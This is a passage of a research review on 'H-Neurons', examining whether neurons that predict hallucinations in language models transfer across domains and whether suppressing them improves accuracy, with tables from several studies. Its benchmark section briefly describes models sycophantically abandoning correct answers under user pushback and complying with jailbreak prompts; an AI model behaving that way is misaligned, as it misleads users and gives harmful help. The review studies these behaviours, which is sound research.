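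The control intervention can't settle this either. Cavus and colleagues found that suppressing the selected neurons shifted accuracy by a small but detectable amount, which is evidence that they influence the model's answers. To test whether the effect is specific to these neurons, a researcher would have to suppress unselected neurons that correlate with them. If that had the same effect, the selected neurons would have no special role. Cavus and colleagues propose this comparison for future work.

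### Do neurons chosen in one field work in another?

Vaddi and Vaddi tested transfer between subjects much further apart. They asked five open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. They then trained a classifier on each dataset and tested every classifier on all six. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the five models. Rows give the training data, with the type of answer in brackets, and columns give the test data.

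| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (free text) | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal (five options) | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial (three classes) | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science (four options) | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral (two classes) | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
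| Code (two classes) | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

The classifiers average 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Guessing gives 0.5, so they keep only about a fifth of their advantage over guessing in a new domain. All five models show the gap, which ranges from 0.160 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini. Legal and science questions are the main exception, especially in Mistral-7B, where transfer between them reaches 0.873 in one direction and 0.845 in the other.

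Some individual results are far below 0.5, which means the classifier ranks answers the wrong way round. On moral questions, a classifier trained on legal questions scored 0.256 in Phi-3.5-mini, and one trained on code scored 0.210 in Nemotron-4B. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the same neurons can predict errors in one domain and correct answers in another.

These figures may be unreliable. The test sets contain only 26 to 264 answers, and Nemotron's code classifier barely worked even on code (0.563), so it is unclear what it had learned. When Vaddi and Vaddi refitted their classifiers with different random seeds, the lists of neurons overlapped by only 0.467 on average.

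Their version of CETT also leaves out the division by the length of the layer's whole output. Many neurons in a layer with a large output therefore get high scores at once, and the classifier may respond to overall activity instead of particular neurons. Their scores can also be negative, unlike the original ones.

The tasks matter even more, because they are all classification tasks, and most people wouldn't call a wrong label a hallucination. The model has to classify the sentiment of a phrase in the financial dataset, whether an action is acceptable in the moral one, and whether a program has a security flaw in the code one.

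### Different knowledge or a different kind of task?

Classifiers transfer much better between datasets that ask for the same kind of answer. Cavus and colleagues used three sets of open questions with short answers, and all six transfers between them were better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.726. A classifier trained on TriviaQA reached 0.868 on BioASQ, even though trivia and biomedicine share little knowledge, but one trained on BioASQ reached only 0.626 on TriviaQA.

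In the study by Vaddi and Vaddi, the domains differ in both subject and task, so the gap could come from either. They attribute the link between law and science to the logical reasoning both require. But these are also the only two multiple-choice datasets of the six, which seems at least as good an explanation. The moral and code datasets share a two-way format but don't transfer to each other. This is only weak evidence against the format explanation, because errors on code were barely detectable.

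The format could also produce the scores below 0.5. Suppose a model says "yes, flawed" for 80 of 100 programs and is wrong about 40 of them, but is wrong about only 4of the 20 for which it says "no". A neuron that is active whenever the model says "yes" will then predict errors, even though it has no special connection with falsehood. If the model says "yes" to moral questions only when the case is clear, the same neuron will predict correct answers there.

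Several experiments have tested the same knowledge with a different task. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained classifiers on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was close to zero, meaning the classifiers classified true statements as false and vice versa. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

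*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) trained a classifier on yes/no judgements and tested it on judgements in which the model replied A or B. With strong regularisation, the classifier scored 0.82 on the original format and about 0.80 on the new ones. With weak regularisation, it scored 0.79 on the original format but only 0.69 or 0.62 on the new ones, depending on which letter stood for which answer. Vaddi and Vaddi chose their penalty by performance within the training domain, which does not guard against this drop.

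Lee and colleagues compared the directions that separate true from false answers in the running vector, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Directions from two halves of TruthfulQA that covered different categories of question had a similarity of 0.85, but directions from different datasets had a similarity of only 0.12. In a small pilot, a direction that worked on the answers supplied with TruthfulQA did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.477) on answers the model itself had written to TruthfulQA questions.

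The knowledge a task requires probably matters as well. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained L1 classifiers on seven datasets and found that most pairs of datasets shared less than 15% of their selected units. TriviaQA and NQ shared more than 30%, and classifiers transferred well between them. Transfer was poor for BioASQ, even though its questions also call for written answers. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports near-random hallucination detection outside the training data, even between question-answering tasks with a similar structure.

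On balance, the kind of task seems to explain more of the gap than the subject does. One could test this directly by asking a model the same legal and trivia questions in both free-text and multiple-choice form, then checking whether the selection of neurons depends more on the subject or the format.

A common signal can exist even when classifiers transfer poorly, according to Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Their classifiers for ordinary true and false statements almost completely failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. But a classifier trained on all the types of falsehood together detected each of them well. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along a shared direction like this slightly reduced its preference for correct over incorrect answers, while most directions specific to one domain slightly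 increased it. The signal that predicts falsehood most widely may therefore be a poor target for intervention.

### What this means for suppression

Turning down ten neurons may hardly change a model's answers if many others carry the same signal to later layers. This may be why Vaddi and Vaddi saw almost no effect when they set their selected neurons to zero. Researchers could instead suppress the whole group of correlated neurons, but that would lose much of the appeal of a small intervention. It would also increase the risk of side effects, because neurons that correlate at 0.7 still vary in ways they don't share, and some of that variation may serve other purposes.

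Neurons chosen using trivia questions may also be the wrong ones to suppress in other domains. The classifiers trained on general questions scored 0.582 on law and 0.510 on code, so in code the activity of their neurons barely predicts whether an answer is right. Suppressing those neurons would alter correct and incorrect answers alike, so there is no reason to expect a net gain. If the neurons predict correct answers in the new domain and also help produce them, suppression would do harm. The scores below 0.5 make this possible but don't show that it happens, because they measure how well the neurons predict errors, not whether they affect the answers.

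The operator of a legal assistant would therefore need to select neurons using legal questions, phrased as users phrase them, and then check how suppressing those neurons affects the answers. A general chatbot is harder, because it would need either one set of neurons that works for every type of question or a reliable way to recognise the type and switch sets. For code, even the classifiers trained on code averaged only 0.585, so this method has not yet found a set worth suppressing.

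## Does suppressing them make answers more accurate?

Gao and colleagues used trivia questions to find their neurons. They then multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 in six models and measured, on four benchmarks, how often each model complied with something it should have resisted. They did not report how this scaling affected ordinary factual accuracy.

| Benchmark | What the model faces | What counts as compliance |
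|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | A question with a false premise, for example about a cat's feathers | Answering without correcting the premise |
| FaithEval | A passage of made-up information and a question about it | Choosing the answer that fits the passage |
| Sycophancy | A user who doubts the model's correct answer without giving a reason | Switching to a wrong answer |
| Jailbreak | A harmful request in a prompt meant to get past safety training | Giving harmful information |

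Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four. The average slope was about 3.03 in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones. Compliance is a percentage, so a slope of 3 should mean a rise of about 3 percentage points for each increase of 1 in the factor. At that rate, removing the neurons completely (going from 1 to 0) would lower compliance by only 2 or 3 points, and tripling their activity would raise it by 5 or 6. Two thirds of the tested range is amplification, so the slopes mostly describe the effect of strengthening the neurons.

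Compliance doesn't always change steadily as the scaling factor rises. On FalseQA and Jailbreak, it dipped in some models at intermediate factors. On the sycophancy test, Gemma-3-4B gave in more often at first and then less often. Gao and colleagues suspect that strong amplification pushes the model's internal state outside its normal range. They compared H-Neurons with random neurons for detection but don't describe doing so for scaling, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect scaling random neurons would also have produced.

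### What the compliance tests leave open

FalseQA measures one kind of hallucination, because any description of a cat's feathers is false. But it includes only questions with false premises, so a model that objected to every premise, true or false, would get a perfect score. The problem with FaithEval, described earlier, is that it counts following the supplied text as a fault. The jailbreak test measures safety, and a model can refuse to help build a weapon without knowing any more facts.

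The sycophancy test comes closest to measuring ordinary accuracy, since part of it uses TriviaQA and TruthfulQA questions. The model answers, is told "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and then gives a final answer. The score counts only the correct answers the model abandons, not the wrong ones it corrects.

Suppose a model first gets 60 of 100 questions right. After the challenge, it abandons 12 right answers and corrects 10 wrong ones, so it ends with 58 right. With its neurons suppressed, it abandons only 6 right answers but corrects only 2 wrong ones, so it ends with 56. Its sycophancy rate falls from 20% to 10%, but its final accuracy is also lower. Suppression may not have this effect in practice, but the published score doesn't show whether a model has become more resistant to pressure or just more stubborn.

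Many readers have nevertheless taken *H-Neurons* to show that suppression makes answers more accurate. Ramón Saquete (2026), a search-engine consultant, called it "a major breakthrough in reducing hallucinations" in the title of a blog post. Chen and colleagues, in their study of invented references, also cite it as showing that suppressing these neurons reduces errors on factual questions.

The paper doesn't show that suppressing the neurons greatly reduces hallucination without harming the model's other abilities. Gao and colleagues ran TriviaQA with the neurons suppressed, but they used the result to choose which neurons to keep, and they report no score for it in the main text. They also report no test of fluency, reasoning or coding under suppression. They consider simple suppression insufficient.

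### Direct tests on factual questions

Cavus and colleagues ran the missing accuracy test on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They suppressed the neurons they had selected and scored the models on 500 held-out questions with five random seeds. They also tried doubling the same neurons' activations, and intervened on the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers.

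| Condition | Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, 9 neurons | MedGemma 4B on BioASQ, 7 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons | 48.2% | 50.4% |

Suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points in Gemma and 0.9 in MedGemma. On 500 questions, that is about 12 fewer right answers for Gemma and 4 or 5 fewer for MedGemma. Both drops are statistically significant (p < 0.001 and p = 0.026). Cavus and colleagues interpret them as support for the claim that the neurons influence the model's answers.

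It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from these particular neurons. In Gemma, intervening on random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half the loss from the selected ones, which leaves 1.0 point that might be specific to the selected neurons. In MedGemma, intervening on random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, while intervening on the selected ones lowered it by 0.9. Because seven random neurons can change the score by 1.8 points, a change of 0.9 is weak evidence about the effect of any chosen set.

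Cavus and colleagues write that suppressing random neurons doesn't reproduce the effect, but their significance test compares suppression only with the unmodified model. The table also gives no spread for the random-neuron results, so we can't tell how much another random draw would have differed.

Doubling the neurons' strength lowered accuracy, as removing them did. If these neurons simply pushed the model towards false answers, removing them should have raised accuracy. One explanation is that training has adjusted the whole network to work with them at their normal strength, so a change in either direction makes it slightly worse.

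The way the neurons were selected may also help explain the different results. Gao and colleagues keep only neurons with positive weights, which are more active in false answers. Cavus and colleagues keep every neuron with a nonzero weight, so their nine may include some that are more active in true answers. Suppressing both kinds together could easily cancel out a benefit. Their experiment is therefore not quite a test of the original H-Neurons, and repeating it with only the positive weights would be an easy and useful check.

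The drop in accuracy also doesn't show whether Gemma hallucinated more or less often, because Cavus and colleagues presumably used the same judge as before, which marks refusals as incorrect. Some of the 12 right answers that Gemma lost may have become refusals instead of errors. Some of its false answers may also have become refusals, which would not have changed the score because the judge marks both as incorrect.

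Vaddi and Vaddi found even less of an effect. They scaled the selected neurons by factors of 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 3 in three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and tested the models on 200 held-out questions from each of six domains. Setting the neurons to zero raised the error rate in the domain they came from by 0.19 percentage points, well within chance (p = 0.316), and changed it by 0.01 points in other domains. Tripling the neurons changed the error rate by less than half a point. Scaling random neurons had practically no effect at any factor.

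Most of those tasks ask the model to pick a label or an option, so a weak effect would change the answer only when two options were nearly tied. The test is therefore rather insensitive to weak effects, but it rules out large ones for these neurons and tasks. It also casts doubt on Vaddi and Vaddi's earlier warning that suppressing neurons from one domain might increase hallucination in another. They didn't observe such an increase when they tried it.

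Vankadaru and colleagues used steering instead of scaling, on medical questions. In each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they steered the activations of the layer where detection worked best. They did this in three ways: through the neurons with the highest CETT scores, along the strongest overall pattern separating false from correct answers, and along the difference between the averages for the two kinds of answer. They compared the results with those from steering random neurons, steering along unrelated directions, and making no change.

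Steering the selected neurons shifted the model's output by 0.012 on the study's measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.0002 to 0.0096, so the true difference may be zero. Steering more strongly didn't make correct answers more or less likely. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, targeted steering never did significantly better than the controls.

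In some of those 16 comparisons, steering had little chance of showing an advantage because the model made so few errors. On one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B was wrong on only 89 of 4,992 questions, so the fifth of the data reserved for testing would contain about 18 errors. But on the two sets of medical exam questions, the models were wrong between 22% and 75% of the time, and steering had no advantage there either.

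A likely reason is the redundancy described in the previous section. In BioMistral-7B, one of the medical models, a detector using 500 random neurons from the best layer reached an AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.808 for the best detector. If almost any set of a few hundred neurons carries the signal, changing a small selected group leaves most of it in place.

None of these three studies found that interfering with the selected neurons made answers to factual questions more accurate. Accuracy either showed no measurable change or fell by up to 2.4 points. All the models are open-weight, date from 2025 or earlier, and have at most 8 billion parameters, so larger or newer models could behave differently.

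### Gains on invented references

The most encouraging result comes from Chen and colleagues, who asked Qwen2.5-32B to list academic references from memory. They checked each field of a reference separately against OpenAlex, a database of published research, and had a second model search the web in doubtful cases. Two experts reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 93%.

They had some reason for selecting a separate group of 30 to 224 neurons for each field. When Chen and colleagues trained detectors on the model's running vector, these reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on the field they were trained on but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others, so a detector for false titles was almost useless for false author names. Detectors transferred between fields noticeably better in Mistral-Small-24B.

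They then set each group of neurons to zero and had the model write new references on the same topics. The table shows the percentage of correct entries in each field, based on only about 100 references per row. Bold marks the field the suppressed neurons came from.

| Neurons set to zero | Title | Authors | Year | Venue | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 17.5 | 48.5 | 41.2 | 54.6 |
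| 224 title neurons | **82.8** | 20.2 | 54.5 | 41.4 | 55.6 |
| 78 author neurons | 69.1 | **23.7** | 45.4 | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| 129 year neurons | 77.8 | 23.2 | **46.5** | 44.4 | 59.6 |
| 51 venue neurons | 73.2 | 20.6 | 40.2 | **35.1** | 52.6 |
| 30 DOI neurons | 77.1 | 18.8 | 42.7 | 40.6 | **55.2** |
| Random neurons | 59.9 | 15.3 | 40.8 | 35.2 | 49.1 |

Accuracy rose by 6.5 points for titles and 6.2 for authors, stayed about level for DOIs, and fell by 2.0 points for years and 6.1 for venues. The average gain across the five targeted fields is about 1 point.

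Weaker suppression, at a factor of 0.5, brought the venue score back up to 41.1% and raised the author score slightly further, to 24.2%, but the gain in titles disappeared. Improving titles would therefore require full suppression, which lowers the venue score.

Every reference in the test must fill in the same five fields, and the model has no option to decline. The higher title score therefore can't come from declining more often, as an improvement on other tests might. But the model writes a different list of references each time, so it may have cited better-known papers after suppression. Naming a paper and asking for its authors or year, with and without suppression, would check whether the model remembers that paper better.

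The neurons' effects also aren't very specific to one field. Suppressing the year neurons improved every field except the year, and suppressing the title neurons helped the year more than it helped the authors or the venue. This seems inconsistent with the near-chance transfer between detectors, but a neuron can influence a field without being useful for detecting errors in it.

Suppressing the title neurons raised title accuracy by 6.5 points over the unmodified model, which is the comparison that matters to a user. The comparison with random neurons makes the result look stronger than it is, because suppressing random neurons cut accuracy by 16.4 points, which widens the gap to 22.9 points. That drop is surprising, since 224 neurons are 0.013% of the total and suppressing random neurons made almost no difference in the study by Vaddi and Vaddi.

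Chen and colleagues regard amplification as their clearest evidence that the neurons influence errors. Multiplying the title neurons by 4 cut correct titles from 76.3% to 4.7%, and the targeted field got worse in all five cases. But amplifying the title neurons also cut correct authors to zero and correct DOIs to 2.4%, which looks more like a general breakdown than a stronger tendency to invent titles. Chen and colleagues don't report amplifying random neurons by the same factor.

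Multiplying the DOI neurons by 4 lowered the DOI score, but it raised the year score from 48.5% to 57.7% and the venue score from 41.2% to 52.6%, the highest for either field in the experiment. This is even odder, because amplifying supposed hallucination neurons would be expected to make answers less accurate. Since unpredicted changes can be this large, the gains of about 6 points for titles and authors are promising but need repeating on more references.

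Chen and colleagues checked the quality and fluency of the text only by testing whether the output was correctly formatted. With the selected neurons suppressed, the format was valid in 100% of cases.

### How removing something can reveal a right answer

Suppressing neurons adds no information, but it can improve an answer if the model already has the right one and something else outweighs it.

A language model scores every candidate for the next word and usually picks the one with the highest score. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives Sydney 5.5 and Canberra 5.0, and that one neuron contributes 0.8 to Sydney's score and nothing to Canberra's. Removing that neuron lowers Sydney's score to 4.7, so the model answers Canberra.

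Now suppose the model never learned the capital, so Canberra scores 2.0 and Melbourne scores 5.0. Removing the same neuron makes the model answer Melbourne, which is also wrong. If the first word of "I don't know" scored 5.2, the model would say that instead. Removing the neuron can therefore correct an error, replace it with another or make the model say it doesn't know, depending on what else the model has stored.

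In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced false answers in Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J to two causes. In some cases, the feed-forward blocks of the lower layers held too little knowledge about the subject. In others, attention heads in the upper layers failed to select the correct answer. Suppression could reveal a correct answer only in the second case. Yu and colleagues took the opposite approach and restored the model's internal process for recalling facts.

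Gao and colleagues' selection method probably favours errors that suppression can't correct, because it keeps false answers only from questions that the model gets wrong ten times out of ten. If the model had stored the right answer but given it slightly less weight than a wrong one, at least one of ten varied attempts would probably have produced it. Many of the selected neurons may therefore be active when the model lacks the fact. Suppressing neurons chosen from questions that the model sometimes gets right might raise accuracy more, although the labels would be noisier.

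*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) gives an example of a hidden right answer in GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. For each of 20 factual prompts, Balogh used the attribution method of Dai and colleagues to find the 20 most influential neurons in the last feed-forward block. Setting these neurons to zero made the correct word more likely, by 8.0 percentage points on average, whereas zeroing such neurons in BERT had made it less likely.

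Many of the neurons appeared for nearly every prompt, so they can't have been storing individual facts. According to Balogh, they push the model towards common words such as "the" and "in", and removing them lets the model give an answer the attention blocks had already supplied.

A higher probability doesn't always mean more right answers. Balogh also compared the model's predictions with and without the whole last feed-forward block. On the roughly 38% of tokens where seven neurons that monitor the text were all active, the block lowered the average probability of the correct next token by 2 points. But on those tokens it moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it only 3,530 times. Deleting the block there would have raised the average probability of the correct token but made the model's top choice wrong more often. The 8.0-point gain shows that removal can reveal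 an answer, but measuring accuracy would still require counting how many final answers become correct.

Researchers had seen benefits from removal before H-Neurons. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, introduced a method called LASER that deletes parts of a model's weight matrices after training. It relies on the fact that any matrix W is a sum of simple terms:

W = s_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + s_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

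Each term measures how far the input points along v_i and adds a multiple of u_i to the output. The number s_i sets the term's strength, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. LASER keeps the strongest terms of a chosen matrix and deletes the rest.

Surprisingly, deleting terms from one of a model's matrices often improved its performance on a task. The project page, *LASER*, reports gains that sometimes reached 20 to 30 percentage points. Those gains depend on choosing the right matrix and the right amount to delete for each task, so they don't show that one edit improves a model in general. Each deleted term also combines many neurons, so LASER is a much broader change than suppressing a few of them. The results do show that a trained model can contain material that makes some of its answers worse.

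### How suppression could make a model decline

If suppression made a model decline more often, its hallucination rate could fall, but this could not raise its accuracy as a share of all questions, because a declined question is not a correct answer. Suppression should make a model decline more often if Gao and colleagues are right that H-Neurons represent a general tendency to comply, since answering an unanswerable question is one way of giving users what they seem to want.

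Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found part of the mechanism that determines whether a model answers a question. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal vector down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of these directions respond to whether the model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but changing these directions also altered how often the chat version refused to answer, which suggests that chat training reused an existing mechanism.

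The directions also disrupt attention heads that normally carry facts about the named person or thing to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Recognition therefore seems to affect both whether the model answers and which facts it can use.

A model may decline to answer by default, with a familiar name switching that default off. It would then hallucinate when the name is familiar but it lacks the requested fact. For example, it might recognise a minor novelist, start to answer a question about the novelist's birthplace, and make up a town. If H-Neurons help to switch off the default, suppressing them would make the model decline more often instead of hallucinating, but it would also decline some questions it could have answered. None of the suppression experiments tested whether H-Neurons have this role.

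The default may be weak because of how developers train and grade models. Gao and colleagues point out that pre-training rewards a plausible continuation whether or not it is true, so a model that lacks a fact still learns to give an answer. Kalai and colleagues add that later training and most benchmarks favour guessing confidently over admitting uncertainty.

The scoring scheme introduced earlier, in which an error costs L points, shows why guessing pays. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

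p − L(1 − p)

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, answering has an expected score above zero when p, the chance of being right, is greater than L/(1 + L). With no penalty for errors, L is 0, and even a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth making. At L = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and at L = 3, only if it is more than 75% sure.

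A model trained under the first rule will answer many questions that a careful user would prefer it to decline. If suppression makes it decline 20 questions, each of which it had a 10% chance of answering correctly, it loses about 2 right answers and avoids about 18 false ones. Its score would fall slightly on a benchmark that counts only right answers.

The result from Cavus and colleagues could be a loss of this kind. Gemma's share of right answers on TriviaQA fell by 2.4 percentage points when the neurons were suppressed. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, suppression was worthwhile only if the share of wrong answers fell by more than 2.4 points. For that to happen, the share of questions the model declined must have risen by more than 4.8 points. Sorting the existing responses into right, wrong and declined would show whether it did.

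## Why might suppressing a neuron damage other abilities?

Suppressing a neuron by a fixed factor affects it in every task the model performs. An operator who turns down nine neurons to stop Gemma from inventing answers also turns them down when Gemma translates a letter or fixes a program. If those neurons help with such tasks, Gemma will probably do worse at them. The risk depends on how a network divides work among its neurons, which researchers debated publicly in the autumn of 2026.

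### More features than neurons

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) describes the standard theory of how a network can represent many more features of the text, such as "this is about dogs", than it has neurons. In this theory, called superposition, each feature is a pattern of activation across several neurons. In an example from *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Deleting neuron 1 would damage "cat" and "chair" but not "bread". Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it appears to have several unrelated jobs.

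Suppose two neurons, A and B, carry three features. The pull towards a familiar but wrong answer has the activation pattern (1, 0), French text has (0.6, 0.8) and Spanish text has (−0.6, 0.8). A later layer detects French by adding 0.6 times A's activation to 0.8 times B's.

| What is present | Activations of A and B | French detector | Activations with A set to zero | French detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
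| Pull towards the wrong answer | (1, 0) | 0.60 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| French text | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | (0, 0.8) | 0.64 |
| Spanish text | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 | (0, 0.8) | 0.64 |

Setting A to zero removes the pull towards the wrong answer. It also weakens the French signal by 36%, and every later layer then receives the same signal for French and Spanish. Halving A leaves half of the unwanted pull, but the detector still gives 0.82 for French and 0.46 for Spanish.

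Suppressing a shared neuron can also improve an unrelated ability. In the top row, the wrong-answer feature activated the French detector at 0.60 before the change, even though no French was present. Suppressing A removes this interference, which networks can tolerate if the features that share neurons seldom occur together.

### Does sharing make harm unavoidable?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LANCET*, offer a mathematical argument that interventions on single neurons have side effects. It concerns factuality and faithfulness, and it uses a loss for each, a number that falls as the model gets better. The gradient of a loss lists, for every neuron in a layer, how fast the loss changes as that neuron's activation rises. The argument has four steps:

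1. Factuality and faithfulness depend on each other, so their gradients are not orthogonal. That is, if one multiplies the two gradients neuron by neuron and adds up the products, the average over many inputs is not zero.
2. Suppose every neuron mattered to only one of the two abilities. Each product would then contain a zero, and so the sum would be zero.
3. This contradicts step 1, so at least some neurons matter to both.
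4. If k is such a neuron and g_k is its entry in the faithfulness gradient, changing its activation by Δh_k changes the faithfulness loss by about g_k × Δh_k, which is not zero.

Steps 2 and 3 follow from step 1, but Wang, Li and colleagues assume step 1 instead of measuring it. Their reason is that retrieving a fact often influences the reasoning needed to present it. This is plausible, and they also report that one existing truthfulness method sharply lowered a faithfulness score, but neither point shows how large the overlap is.

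The conclusion of step 3 is also weaker than it looks. A trained network hardly ever has a gradient entry of exactly zero, so by this definition nearly every neuron matters to both abilities, even if only slightly. And even if a layer contains some neurons that matter much to both, the few that someone wants to suppress may not be among them.

The biggest gap in the argument is that step 4 does not establish harm. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and an entry of 0.2 in the factuality gradient. Setting the activation to zero changes the factuality loss by about 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4, which is an improvement. If the neuron's entry in the faithfulness gradient is −0.3, the faithfulness loss rises by about 0.6 and faithfulness gets worse. If the entry is +0.3, the loss falls by about 0.6 and both abilities improve. The gradients are not orthogonal in either case. The derivation by Wang, Li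 and colleagues therefore shows only that faithfulness changes, although their introduction says that broad suppression "inevitably harms faithfulness".

Step 4 is also a first-order estimate, which extends the slope at the current activation in a straight line. Setting a neuron to zero can be a large change from that activation. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports exploratory experiments on Gemma-2-2B in which this kind of estimate picked candidate neurons well but overestimated the effect of larger interventions. It attributes the overestimates to normalisation (the model rescales its running vector before each block uses it) and to interactions in later layers.

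The straight line can also predict too little harm. Multiplying a neuron by α is the same as scaling its column of weights, and training has already adjusted those weights to keep the average loss on the training data low. The slope of the loss is therefore close to zero near these values, and most of the harm comes from the loss's curvature and grows roughly with (1 − α)². Halving a neuron would then do about a quarter of the harm of deleting it, and would keep half the benefit if the benefit grows in a straight line. This is an idealisation, because later training moves a chat model's weights away from these values and the benefit may not grow in a straight line. In the study of invented references, the gain in correct titles disappeared at a factor of 0.5.

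The *LANCET* argument is a reason to test for side effects, but not a basis for predicting how large they will be or whether they will be harmful.

### Do most neurons have only one job?

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the theory of superposition in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread their best evidence for it. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share.

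The essay, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, attributes most other apparent mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by responding to one pattern and then comes to respond to related ones. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" comes to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

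The main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. In a passage quoted on the blog thezvi, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is presumably the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. If so, a neuron whose poles each have one function may still have two functions, and scaling down its activation would weaken both.

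In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give separate support for studying neurons directly. They found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features that sparse autoencoders extract, so describing the model's computation in terms of neurons can be about as compact. Even when the description is compact, the few neurons that account for one answer may also contribute to thousands of others.

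Researchers quickly disputed what the audit shows. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

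Nanda's point about definitions seems important in light of the figures for an older model. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata, working with newer AI tools, now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The network is the same, so the increase must come from better tools, a different sample or a more generous standard, and nobody has published a breakdown. thezvi, which is broadly favourable to the essay, also warns against treating the jump from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like comparison.

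The two theories predict different side effects from suppressing a neuron. Under superposition, a neuron's other functions could be anything, so suppressing a hallucination neuron might damage French grammar or long division, and only broad testing would reveal it. Under recursive generalisation, the damage should mostly affect related things. Suppressing the "iy" neuron might impair the model's handling of "do it yourself", but there would be no special reason to worry about division. That would make side effects easier to predict, though not necessarily smaller.

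Even if the 90% figure is right, it may not apply to H-Neurons. Gao and colleagues selected only 0.001% to 0.035% of the neurons in each model, so all of the H-Neurons could fall within the 2 to 4% that Cammarata doesn't yet understand. H-Neurons also aren't a random sample, because the selection favours neurons that respond to something as abstract as being wrong.

### One job, many tasks

A neuron with a single clear job can still be needed for many tasks. For example, a neuron might become active when the next word should be a specific name. It would help the model make up a birthplace for a minor novelist, but it would also help it correctly name the capital of Peru, find the tenant's name in a lease, or refer to a variable in a program. Suppressing the neuron would affect all of these tasks.

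Nanda similarly says in the *Hindustan Times* article that a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a dangerous plan when it is active alongside another neuron. Knowing what a neuron responds to is therefore not enough to know everything it does in the network.

There is good evidence that different tasks share neurons. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, studied seven open-weight models on seven tasks. Three were sets of multiple-choice legal questions, and the others covered mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. For every neuron they multiplied its activation by the slope of the correct answer's probability, which estimates how much probability would be lost if the neuron were silent. They then took the top 0.5% for each task and counted the neurons on all seven lists. (Their count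 includes units in the attention blocks.)

| Model | Neurons in the top 0.5% | On all seven lists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,570 | 2,055 | 37% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 | 20% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9,338 | 1,310 | 14% |
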